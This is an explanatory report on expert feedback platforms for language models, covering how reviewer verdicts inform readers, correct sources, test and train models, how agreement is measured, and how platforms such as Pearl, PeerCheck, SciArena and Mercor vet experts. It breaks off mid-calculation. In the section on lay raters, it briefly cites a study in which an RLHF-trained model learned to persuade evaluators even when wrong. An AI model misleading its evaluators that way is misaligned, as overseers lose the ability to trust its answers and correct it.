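# Expert feedback platforms for language models: accuracy, expert disagreement and reviewer bias

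## What is expert feedback on a language model, and how does it reach the model?

A language model is a computer program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An expert feedback platform is a system that collects judgements of a model's answers from people whose expertise the operator has checked, such as physicians for medical answers or lawyers for legal ones. A reviewer is a person who judges answers on such a platform, and a verdict is a single judgement recorded by one reviewer. A verdict may be a score or a pass/fail mark for one answer, or a choice between two answers.

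Collecting expert verdicts is now an industry. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report by Gold from February 2026, describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks models questions as a patient would and as a doctor would, then grades the replies. She works through Mercor, a company that recruits tens of thousands of experts for AI developers. An analyst at the data firm Pitchbook estimated the whole market at $17 billion or more. Most of that money pays for training, but a verdict can also be used in ways that don't change the model.

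### Where a verdict can go

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a site where registered physicians reply. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix a subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The physician said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drain between the ribs. The model's answer was that surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. This answer was fluent and suitably cautious, but it was wrong if the physician was right.

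Suppose a lung specialist reviews this answer on a feedback platform. She sees the question and the model's reply, marks the reply as a fail, and adds two lines about the drain.

The platform can publish her verdict as a label that warns the next person who opens this answer. Someone who asks the same question in different words will not see the warning, because the model writes a new answer each time and the label is attached only to the old one.

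The operator can also correct the stored material a service uses to answer questions. Some services keep approved answers to common questions. Others look up documents when a question arrives and give them to the model along with it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the bad advice came from an error on a page, correcting the page corrects later answers that draw on it, but does not change what the model learned in training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access or other tools to measure only what each had learned in training. Good sources do not guarantee good answers. The same paper cites earlier work on commercial legal research tools in the United States, which answered incorrectly between 17% and 33% of the time even though they used retrieval.

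A third use of expert feedback is to test models. Developers can add the question about the emphysema, with the drain as its reference answer, to a benchmark, a fixed set of questions they use to compare models. OpenAI says that it evaluated the models behind its product for hospitals through physician-led testing, according to Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026), and one of the benchmarks was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians helped to build. Writing test questions takes experts a lot of work. Manrique and colleagues received 1,084 questions on Colombian law, discarded 42, and edited 93% of the rest at least once before approving them. A test question can reveal a fault in a model but doesn't correct it. Developers also have to choose between testing and training when they use a question, because it no longer tests much once a model has trained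 on it.

Lastly, the developer can turn the verdict into a training signal, a number or label that determines which answers training makes more likely. Only this use changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it uses to compute every answer. The change affects all later users, including those who ask about something else.

Correcting a chatbot in conversation does not necessarily change the underlying model. OpenAI has said that it does not train its foundation models on conversations in ChatGPT Health, according to *Why ChatGPT Health worries — and excites — physicians* in Becker's. A physician who corrects the chatbot there may therefore improve only the rest of that conversation.

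Text in a conversation can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make one model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. For one expert, the model matched the score exactly 9% of the time without help, 30% with a few of that expert's scored examples in the prompt, and 46% after further training on them. For another expert, examples in the prompt produced more exact matches than training did, 42% against 34%. Unlike training, the examples stop affecting the model once they are no longer in the prompt.

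### How feedback changes the model

Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly wherever a prediction is off. The resulting model continues text very well, but the web pages it learns from contain bad medical advice as well as good. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

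Their remedy at OpenAI, a model called InstructGPT, set the pattern for much later work. Forty contractors, chosen by a screening test, wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a given answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each answer without any human review, and the training procedure adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

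In the emphysema example, the specialist sees the model's answer beside another that recommends the drain, and she picks the drain. Her choice trains the reward model to score the second answer higher. Together with thousands of other choices, it also shapes how the reward model scores answers that no reviewer has seen. A modest number of verdicts can therefore steer a model on almost any question, and any faults in those verdicts carry over too. Ouyang and colleagues note that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

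The procedure worked by the measures of the time. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A careful lay reader can catch that kind of error by comparing the summary with the text, but can't catch a wrong treatment that way.

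A written correction can serve more directly as training material. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model uses a person's comment to rewrite its first answer several times, a scoring function selects the best rewrite, and the researchers train the model on it. With this method, the specialist's two lines about the drain would shape the answer the model is trained on.

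A bare preference doesn't show whether the reviewer picked the second answer because it mentioned the drain, because of its tone, or because it was shorter. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses of single-number rewards. Developers have therefore turned to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a reviewer uses to mark an answer. The criteria for the emphysema answer might be that it names a collapsed lung as the usual cause, mentions the drain, and sends the patient to a doctor. Mercor's experts write rubrics of this kind after consulting others in their field, then grade answers against them. The rubrics in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) have 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt, which gives the training process a record of which parts of an answer succeeded. According to *JudgmentBench*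 (2026), preferences and rubrics are now the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where no program can simply check the answer.

A training run produces far more answers than experts could mark, so developers have a language model, called an automated judge, apply the rubric instead. In one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), such a judge marked a small model's answers to several hundred prompts, scoring each answer against about seven expert-checked criteria, and its marks served directly as the reward. All the judging cost about $12, whereas experts on Mercor can earn hundreds of dollars an hour. The average mark rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the prompts and then declined.

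A rising score is only as reliable as the judge that awards it, so a small number of expert labels used to check the judge can matter a great deal. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), experts labelled a sample of 100 items, and the researchers checked the automated judge against those labels before trusting its scores as a reward. Labels that testers treat as correct in this way are called gold labels. If the experts were wrong, the check would favour a judge that makes the same mistakes.

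### Why lay raters are not enough

Anyone can see that the answer about lung surgery is polite, clear and on the subject, but judging whether it is true takes medical knowledge. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) divided the rating of 90 model answers to patients' questions in this way. Five physicians rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated how understandable, usable and trustworthy the answers seemed.

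In the HealthTap study, four physicians first sorted the model's answers by accuracy and placed 44% in the lower group. Laypeople then rated those low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers written by doctors. The model was of an older generation, so the 44% figure is a poor guide to current systems. The finding that laypeople had difficulty telling good answers from bad is probably less out of date.

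More recent evidence is more favorable to them. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 pieces of chatbot advice and found that accuracy predicted trust better than anything else they measured. Even so, depending on the piece, between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate. The highest figure was for advice about a headache with disturbed vision. The researchers decided which advice was inaccurate without a clinician's help, and errors that non-clinicians can plant may be easier to spot than those a model makes unprompted.

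The same gap between sounding right and being right appears in law. In the Colombian tests, the best model scored 0.905 out of 1 on multiple-choice questions, but no model exceeded 0.45 for the factual correctness of its free-text answers, and only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct. Manrique and colleagues also scored each answer's relevance to its question and found that relevance correlated negatively with correctness, at −0.46. Both scores came from automated measures, not lay raters, but a rater who favoured relevant answers would have tended to favour less correct ones. Training can make this problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a model trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade its evaluators even when it was wrong.

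*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowds of non-experts often reach the same verdicts as professional fact-checkers on public statements, and that combining their judgements improves them further. Public statements can usually be looked up, though, and the case for experts is strongest where checking a claim takes training.

### Measuring agreement

Experts make mistakes too, so a platform may ask two of them. The simplest measure of how well they match is percentage agreement, the share of answers on which they give the same verdict. Suppose that two reviewers each judge the same 100 answers, with this result:

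| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passes | 70 | 10 |
| Reviewer A fails | 10 | 10 |

Each reviewer passes 80 of the 100 answers, and they agree on 80. Much of this agreement could be due to chance. If each reviewer passed 80% of answers at random, both would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree 68% of the time.

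An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each reviewer had passed only 50 answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. Kappa therefore depends on how many answers pass, so comparing it across different sets of answers is risky. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report a real case similar to the invented one, in which three language models sorted the benchmark's criteria into types. Observed agreement was 0.80, chance agreement was 0.65, and kappa was about 0.43.

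Related coefficients include Krippendorff's alpha, which can be used with several reviewers and missing verdicts, and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical scores.

None of them measures truth. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that people can agree while all misreading the concept in the same way. For example, two physicians who learned the same outdated treatment could reach a kappa of 1.

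### Three reasons for a split verdict

In the table above, 20 answers received one pass and one fail. These disagreements look identical in the platform's records, but they may have different causes, which would need different fixes.

A reviewer may simply make a mistake, such as skipping a line or misremembering a dose. Experts do this surprisingly often on difficult material. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites an earlier study of factual consistency that examined 80 examples on which its three best automated measures all appeared to fail. In 35 of them, the human label was wrong. These were the hardest cases, so they are not a typical sample. A second review can correct such mistakes, often through adjudication, in which another person or a panel makes the final decision.

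Reviewers may disagree because the question is underspecified. If the patient had written only "emphysema", which usually means a lung disease that lung reduction surgery can treat, one reviewer could pass the model's answer and another fail it, and each could be right for the patient they had in mind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in two public preference datasets and traced about a fifth of them to prompts that allowed more than one valid reading. In HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, against 13.2% where the physicians who had classified the prompts saw no uncertainty. More votes do little to resolve such a question, because someone has to supply the missing facts.

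Competent experts may also disagree because they hold different, defensible views. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 model answers about mental health using the same rubric and instructions. Their agreement, measured by ICC, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They differed most over suicide and self-harm, probably because they tolerate risk differently and disagree about how directive a model should be. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this kind of disagreement signal, which should be recorded and studied, and reserves the word noise for slips and unclear instructions. Forcing the psychiatrists' scores into a single verdict would lose that signal.

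An open medical question does not by itself make reviewers disagree more often, however. When the HealthBench physicians had marked a prompt as involving genuine medical ambiguity and no other uncertainty, reviewers split on 13.4% of cases, about the same share as for prompts with no uncertainty. Perhaps they agreed that a good answer should acknowledge the ambiguity.

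## Which expert review platforms have been proposed or built?

Several writers have proposed letting people correct language models' mistakes, much as they can on Wikipedia. A few companies and research groups already run systems in which professionals judge what models write. Most of the proposals don't specify who would be qualified to make a correction. The existing systems check their reviewers in some way, but they differ in what reviewers see, what they record and where the verdict goes.

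### Proposals for correcting models

*wiki ai*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares language models with Wikipedia in its early years. People consult both for quick questions, and teachers give the same advice about both, which is to use them to find sources and not to cite them. But Wikipedia's readers can fix the problems they find, and malicious "corrections" can be filtered out, so there is a reason to expect its articles to improve. The post's author sees no such reason in the case of language models, and sketches a correction tool that might supply one. For the emphysema answer, it would work roughly like this:

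1. The user highlights the sentence about surgery and opens a "corrections wizard".
2. She types the right answer herself, or tells the model what is wrong and lets it suggest a correction, which shows whether it has understood her.
3. She changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, so that it gives the better answer next time. The new instruction can also go into a "skill", a file that the model loads only under specified conditions.
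4. She tests the new instruction on other questions. If she had written "recommend a drain for emphysema", the test would show the model recommending drains to people with the chronic lung disease of that name, and she could narrow the wording.
5. When the instructions become too long, she trains the model further so that it no longer needs them.

The fourth step can catch a correction's side effects, but it can't show whether the correction is true. A user who wrongly believed in the surgery could complete all five steps and leave the model worse. The post mentions filtering bad corrections only as a feature of Wikipedia, and its tool doesn't check the user's knowledge.

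This gap matters less in one use the post describes, where an academic puts a model of her own ideas on her web page. Visitors question it and argue with it, and she reads the conversations and corrects the model wherever it misrepresents her. Nobody has to check her expertise, because she is the best authority on her own views. Visitors might choose between a stable version, with only the revisions she has approved, and an unstable one that also includes revisions the model has made by predicting what she would want. For a model that many people correct together, the post suggests that Wikipedia's rules for moderators may have to be adapted in detail, and that the tool may have to be built first, just as wikis existed before Wikipedia.

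Another forum post, *Wikipedia, but written by AIs*, proposes an AI-written encyclopedia where people could comment on articles and the models would decide whether to change them. The post favors starting this way because people can be wrong too, and because it avoids having to settle disputes among human editors. Several models could also disagree openly, which would make it harder for one company to slant the articles. A lung specialist who objected to the advice about surgery would then have to persuade the models, which may make the same error as the article.

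*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both people and models write notes for Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X attach explanatory notes to posts. Some of the system's own staff helped write the proposal. Only human raters would decide which notes are helpful enough to show. Their ratings would also train the models to write better notes, a process the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. The raters need no professional qualification. The system relies instead on their diversity to keep out one-sided notes, but diversity may not help when most people hold the same medical misconception.

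*Designing an open-source LLM interface and social platforms* proposes something closer to expert review. Users of an open-source chat program would send their conversations to a shared store, where specialised sub-communities would evaluate them double-blind, with identities hidden on both sides. A medical sub-community would still need a way to tell which members are physicians and which are enthusiasts.

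*Is AI Correct?*, a page on Product Hunt, where developers present new products, describes a small website where people post AI answers they are unsure about and "domain experts" mark them correct, partially correct or incorrect. The developers reported more than 24 documented mistakes in subjects such as finance, law and programming. A commenter asked whether the experts were also rated, or whether anyone could claim to be an expert and start judging answers.

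### Pearl: a score for the person who asked

JustAnswer has connected customers with professionals online since 2003, and already had experts whose credentials it had checked. In March 2024, JustAnswer (2024) launched Pearl AI Answer Review, a free service that covered health, law, finance, pets, cars and dozens of other subjects. Users asked a question at Pearl.com and received an answer from ChatGPT. They could then request a review from a professional in the relevant field, who read the conversation and gave the answer a "Trust Score" from 1 (lowest confidence in its accuracy) to 5 (highest). Users who still had concerns could pay to talk to an expert. The company said its network had about 12,000 experts. In April, JustAnswer (2024) offered the same reviews in ChatGPT's own store, through 11 custom versions of the chatbot for subjects such as law and car repair.

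According to the company's description of the service, only one expert scored each conversation, so users would not have seen when experts disagreed. Users also learned more from the paid conversation than from the free score. If the emphysema answer had scored 2, the patient would have known not to rely on it, but he would not have learned about the drain from the score alone.

The service's best-known result came three months after the launch, when JustAnswer's *Verified Human Experts Find 37% of ChatGPT Answers Untrustworthy, Revealing Alarming Risks* (2024) reported that experts had given 37% of the answers they reviewed a score of 3 or lower. In a survey, the experts described 42% of the answers as missing crucial details, 14% as misleading and 4% as giving dangerous information. A veterinarian thought that following one of the dangerous answers, about a pet's wound, could have damaged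 the animal's internal organs.

These percentages don't reliably show how often ChatGPT was wrong, even in 2024. Users chose which answers to send for review, and they probably sent the ones they already doubted. JustAnswer counted a 3, the middle of the scale, as untrustworthy. The company also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells consultations to people who don't trust the chatbot. Models have changed so much since then that the percentages are now only of historical interest. The split between the categories may be more informative, because the experts complained about omissions three times as often as about misleading statements, and a lay reader is unlikely to notice an omission.

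Pearl now sells expert review to other businesses for use in their own products. The customer sees an AI answer at once, and Pearl says an expert verifies it in under three minutes on average. In that time, an expert can recognise a familiar mistake but can't look much up. The company also advertises "Expert Data Licensing & Production" but doesn't say there whether it licenses review scores, so it is unclear whether they are ever used to train a model.

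Pearl also uses its experts' work to test models. Pearl's *Independent AI Benchmarking for Professional Services* explains that the company takes real questions from users and compares each model's answer with one written by an expert. Pearl (2026) reported results for 25 models in May. The best models matched licensed professionals about 70% of the time, and some widely used models dropped to about 20% in certain fields. In the fall edition, Pearl found that newer models did not reliably score higher. GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored 7.3 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

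A model can differ from one expert's answer and still be right, so a score of 70% doesn't mean the model is wrong 30% of the time. The natural comparison is with how often a second expert would match the first on the same questions without seeing the first expert's answers. If two professionals matched each other 75% of the time, a model at 70% would be close to the best score anyone could expect. As in 2024, Pearl has a commercial interest in the result, since low scores for the models give people a reason to buy expert review.

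In January 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sued JustAnswer and its chief executive, alleging that the service misled people seeking expert advice into monthly subscriptions without their affirmative consent. The case is pending and concerns billing, not the quality of the reviews.

### PeerCheck: physicians who sign their reviews

Doximity, a professional network for American physicians, began a program called PeerCheck in December 2025. *PeerCheck™* (Topol, 2025) presented the program as an equivalent of medical peer review for AI answers. Eric Topol, a cardiologist, edits PeerCheck with Regina Benjamin, a former US Surgeon General. The program started with DoxGPT, the company's AI tool for clinicians, and now covers answers from a tool called Doximity Ask.

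Doximity invites physicians to review AI answers to other users' questions in areas related to their expertise, especially the questions clinicians ask most. When a physician validates an answer, her name and a link to her profile appear at the top, and readers can also see when the answer was last reviewed. A physician who changes her mind can have her name removed. Reviewers bear no personal or professional liability for their contributions, and Doximity takes responsibility for what it publishes.

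Doximity shows reviewed answers to later users, so one physician's review of a common question can help many readers. This does little for unusual questions, where clinicians may need help most.

By Doximity's own count, more than 11,000 physicians had contributed over 50,000 reviews to PeerCheck by June 2026. Mullie (2026), in *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions*, calls it the largest program of its kind in the United States. That averages between four and five reviews per physician, so few that it would be hard to tell whether a particular physician is stricter than her colleagues or was given worse answers.

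PeerCheck reviewers judge accuracy, quality of evidence, safety and possible bias. Mullie, who leads clinical AI at Doximity, describes a single loop in which the company uses automated checks, physician-written rubrics and in-product reviews to grade new releases, define training rewards and monitor the system in use. Mullie does not explain how a particular review becomes a reward. Doximity also trains its model with physician feedback on when to search for more evidence, express uncertainty or decline to answer. It treats omitting important information as a safety failure.

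A separate team of board-certified physicians decides which documents the tool may draw on. The team excludes promotional material and papers that haven't been peer reviewed, and it removes old guidelines when new ones appear. In the emphysema case, these physicians could replace a bad source, while a PeerCheck reviewer could address the answer.

Neither Doximity's guidance for reviewers nor Mullie's account explains what happens when two physicians disagree about an answer. The published rules cover only the physician who validates an answer and is then listed as its reviewer. They don't require readers to be told if a second physician considered the answer unsafe. Three names at the top of an answer might therefore mean that three out of three physicians approved it, or three out of five. Doximity may well have an internal procedure, since Topol's launch announcement listed an editorial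 board, oversight by specialty and a process for reducing bias among the things still to be built. Doximity's *The Art and Science of Medicine With Peer-Reviewed AI* called for members of that board.

### SciArena and MedArena: experts who vote between models

Reviewers at Pearl and PeerCheck judge one answer at a time. In an "arena", a person asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Chatbot Arena made this format popular with the general public, and two research groups have since adapted it for experts.

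*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built with Yale and New York University for questions about scientific literature. A user might ask about the current challenges in characterising large RNA molecules. The platform searches a database of papers, selects the 30 most relevant passages and gives them to two randomly chosen models. Each model writes an answer with citations. The platform then removes bold text, bullet points and other formatting that might sway the vote. The user picks one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and can add a reason.

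In the first phase, 102 researchers took part, each of whom had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The site has since opened to the public, with an automated check for suspicious voting. By January 2026 it had collected 20,832 votes on 47 models. Voters declared a tie in 8% of cases and rejected both answers in 3%.

The votes produce a ranking through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each language model a strength and assumes that the difference between two strengths determines how often one beats the other:

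P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings on the standard Elo scale, which is also used in chess. OpenAI's o3 led with 1,151 points, and Claude 4 Opus had 1,072. With a 79-point lead, o3 is expected to win about 61% of the votes between them. A higher-ranked model can therefore lose many individual comparisons, and a high rank doesn't show that any particular answer is correct.

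To test the votes, Zhao and colleagues had a second researcher from a closely related field judge 400 of the comparisons. The two researchers agreed in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. (Weighted kappa treats a small difference between verdicts as less serious than opposite verdicts.) Agreement was highest in healthcare, at 87%, and lowest in the humanities and social sciences, at 78%. When researchers judged their own earlier comparisons again after at least two weeks, they repeated their verdict 94% of the time. Careless reviewers would also have contradicted their own verdicts, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement between researchers.

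The votes from the public site are somewhat less certain. Three of the paper's authors inspected 150 of them and could not judge 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong.

In Search Arena, a similar platform for the general public, citations made an answer more likely to win whether or not they supported its claims. The measured effects were 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, where a positive number means that citations of that kind attracted votes. In SciArena the effects were 0.155 and −0.154, so the researchers favoured answers with supporting citations and tended to vote against those with irrelevant ones. An AI model judged which citations supported the claims, and the two platforms differ in other ways. Still, this is some of the better evidence that experts notice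 errors that other users miss.

The team has published all the votes it collected, so any developer can train a model on them. It also built a test from 2,000 of the votes to measure how well automated judges predict which answer the researcher preferred. The best judge was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same format to medicine. By November 2025 it had collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, after checking the credentials of American users through Doximity or the national register of healthcare providers. Clinicians typed their own questions and could continue the conversation before voting. Only about a third of the questions resembled the factual recall that medical benchmarks usually test. Many of the others were about choosing a treatment, doing paperwork or explaining a condition to a patient.

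Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their votes. About a third of these reasons praised an answer's depth and detail, while only about a fifth concerned its accuracy. This doesn't necessarily mean clinicians care less about accuracy, since both answers may often have been correct. But people who use an arena for their own work often ask because they don't know the answer. A clinician who doesn't know how to treat a rare disorder can judge which of two replies is clearer or more thorough, but she may not be able to tell which is right. PeerCheck avoids this problem by matching questions to physicians who know the area.

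### The paid market: Mercor, Surge and Scale

Most expert verdicts used to train the leading models probably come from outside these platforms. Developers buy them from companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit professionals to write rubrics and grade answers. Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Mint republished in January 2026. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Gold reported that by February Mercor was paying its experts more than $1 million a day, and that software engineers were in the greatest demand, followed by specialists in finance, medicine and law.

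Pay varies widely by profession. A dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour and a poet up to $150, while Mint describes a video editor who joined for up to $45. One contractor, a car journalist who had lost his job after more than 20 years, spent 20 to 30 hours a week criticising news articles written by AI. A contractor working those hours produces far more verdicts than a PeerCheck volunteer with four or five reviews, so the company has a much better chance of learning how strict or consistent he is.

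The market has grown quickly. bianet, a Turkish news site, reported in October 2026 that Mercor's annualised gross revenue had reached roughly $2 billion by June, up from $760 million four months earlier. In 2025, Meta invested $14 billion in Scale and made Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. A developer can therefore own a large part of a company that also collects verdicts for other developers.

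A company that pays experts still has to choose whose judgement a model should learn. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics to make a model funnier. A model trained only on those rubrics would learn what a small group at one university finds funny. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that humour varies by place and that the company would need experts who understand these differences.

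Outsiders can rarely inspect this work. A PeerCheck reader can look up the physician who approved an answer, but a chatbot user can't find out which professionals graded its training answers or what rubrics they used. Contractors may not know much either. Laura Kittel, an academic, told the *Journal* that she understood Mercor's contract to grant an unnamed client rights in her past and future papers. When she tried to change the terms, an AI assistant told her she couldn't. Mercor says the contract covers only material that a contractor chooses to use in a project.

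Some rubrics are public, so outside researchers can examine and dispute them. *PRBench*, by Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, contains 1,100 expert-written tasks in finance and law and 19,356 criteria for marking the answers, or about 18 per task.

Working conditions may affect reviewers' verdicts. A communications specialist, whom bianet calls Victoria because confidentiality clauses in her contract kept her from giving her real name, worked for one of these companies on a project for a leading AI developer. The client cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project tripled, and her paid hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. She was not paid for time spent waiting for tasks. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders seldom answered questions about them. A reviewer in this position has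 a reason to hurry and approve answers she would otherwise check. If the rubric changed halfway through a project, identical answers could also receive different marks even when the experts did not disagree.

This is one anonymous worker's account, and others were happier. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who does this work during slow months, told the *Journal* that she found it rewarding, and the car journalist thought it had improved his writing. But in April 2026 Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle legal claims that it had misclassified contractors, failed to pay them for waiting time, monitored their screens invasively and exposed them to disturbing material. Surge faces legal claims of wage theft and misclassification.

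Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to criticise the model under review, and a spokeswoman said the company had caught some people doing this. A developer who pays for a lawyer's opinion but receives another model's gets none of the expertise it paid for. But the surveillance also creates risks for the experts. A security breach exposed Mercor's recordings of job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers, and several lawsuits followed.

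### Where the verdicts go

Of these running systems, PeerCheck is the only one whose operator says it uses expert reviews both to inform readers and to train its model. The paid market uses verdicts mostly for training and testing, and the arenas use them mainly for testing. The table compares the systems by the four uses of a verdict and lists two of the proposals at the end.

| System | Informs readers of an answer | Corrects stored material | Tests models | Trains models |
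|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Yes, the person who asked | Not described | Yes, with answers written by experts | Not described |
| PeerCheck | Yes, with reviewers' names and a date | Yes, reviewed answers; a separate team of physicians curates the sources | Yes | Yes |
| SciArena | No | No | Yes, models and automated judges | Possible for any developer, since the votes are public |
| MedArena | No | No | Yes | Not described |
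| Mercor, Surge and Scale | No | Not described | Yes | Yes, the main use |
| *wiki ai* (proposal) | No | Yes, the model's standing instructions | Only to check each new instruction | Optional |
| Community Notes with notes written by models (proposal) | Yes, readers of posts on X | No | No | Yes |

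## Who counts as an expert, and how can a platform check?

A lung specialist's verdict on an answer about emphysema is worth more than a layperson's only if she really is a lung specialist and judges answers well. A platform can check whether she is who she claims to be (identity), whether that person holds the qualification (credentials), and whether she judges answers well (competence). A reviewer can pass the first two checks and still judge answers poorly.

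### Identity and credentials

Identity-checking services typically compare a photograph of a passport or driving licence with a live picture of the applicant's face. The comparison catches people who use a doctor's name as their own and people who open several accounts to get more paid work, but it can't show who does the work afterwards. A physician who passes the check can give her login to a student, or paste in a criticism written by a chatbot.

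A platform can check a credential by looking the person up in a professional register. The UK's General Medical Council publishes one that shows whether a doctor has a licence to practise and whether any restrictions apply. This catches invented degrees and doctors who have lost their licences. But anyone can copy a real doctor's name and number from a public register, so the lookup proves little unless the platform also checks the person's identity. The American register of healthcare providers, which MedArena used for some of its clinicians, provides weaker evidence. It lists holders of an identification number used in billing, and the agency that runs it warns that having a number doesn't prove someone is licensed.

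Many fields, including history and most programming, have no register of licensed practitioners. SciArena's first phase used published papers as evidence of expertise instead. Where a licence does exist, it may rest on examinations the holder took 30 years ago, and it covers much more than the holder's own specialty. A dermatologist and a lung specialist, for example, can hold the same basic licence.

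### Testing whether someone judges well

Mercor screens applicants with AI-run video interviews. According to Mint, the company requires a small percentage of applicants to share their screens and show their work. bianet reports that the AI interviewers used in this industry assess the technical depth of answers, but also count "ums" and words per minute, and are used to estimate how logically a candidate thinks from pacing and enunciation. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. That rate doesn't measure whether the company selects the right people, and some applicants with PhDs got no work and couldn't see why.

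A trial task is closer to the job. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, chooses its experts. Every candidate works through a set of cases, some already scored and some deliberately ambiguous. The company looks at how thorough and disciplined the candidate's reasoning is and doesn't require her answers to match its own. It favours people whose conclusions are regularly challenged at work, such as analysts and investigators. A trial task can reveal a specialist who knows her field but skims the answers she reviews, though it may miss one who becomes careless after a few months.

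Hidden test items can catch that kind of decline. The platform mixes answers that already have gold labels into a reviewer's ordinary work without telling her which they are. The test becomes more reliable as she marks more of them. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, a reviewer who judges 90% of answers correctly will pass about 96% of the time, but one who judges only 70% correctly will still pass about 24% of the time. With 100 items and a pass mark of 80, the weaker reviewer will pass less than 2% of the time. Most PeerCheck physicians probably write too few reviews for Doximity to test them this way.

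A hidden test item measures only whether a reviewer agrees with the people who wrote the gold labels, so the platform needs a reason to trust those people before it can rely on the test.

### Goldman's problem

Suppose two physicians disagree about the emphysema answer, and a patient who lacks the training to check their reasoning has to decide which to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson in this position can ever have good grounds for trusting one expert over another, and considers five kinds of evidence. Platform operators face the same problem if the staff who admit the physicians are not physicians themselves.

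The patient could start with the experts' arguments. Most of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. The patient might still notice that one physician answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as a modest sign of greater expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more. The same objection applies to an automated interview that scores pacing.

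The patient could also count how many other experts take each side. Goldman shows with a short calculation that the count can be worthless. Suppose each physician approves 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. One approval is then four times as likely if the answer is correct:

P(A approves | correct) / P(A approves | incorrect) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

If the answer was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is now 4/5, or 80%. To include a second approval, multiply by a second ratio:

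P(B approves | A approved, correct) / P(B approves | A approved, incorrect)

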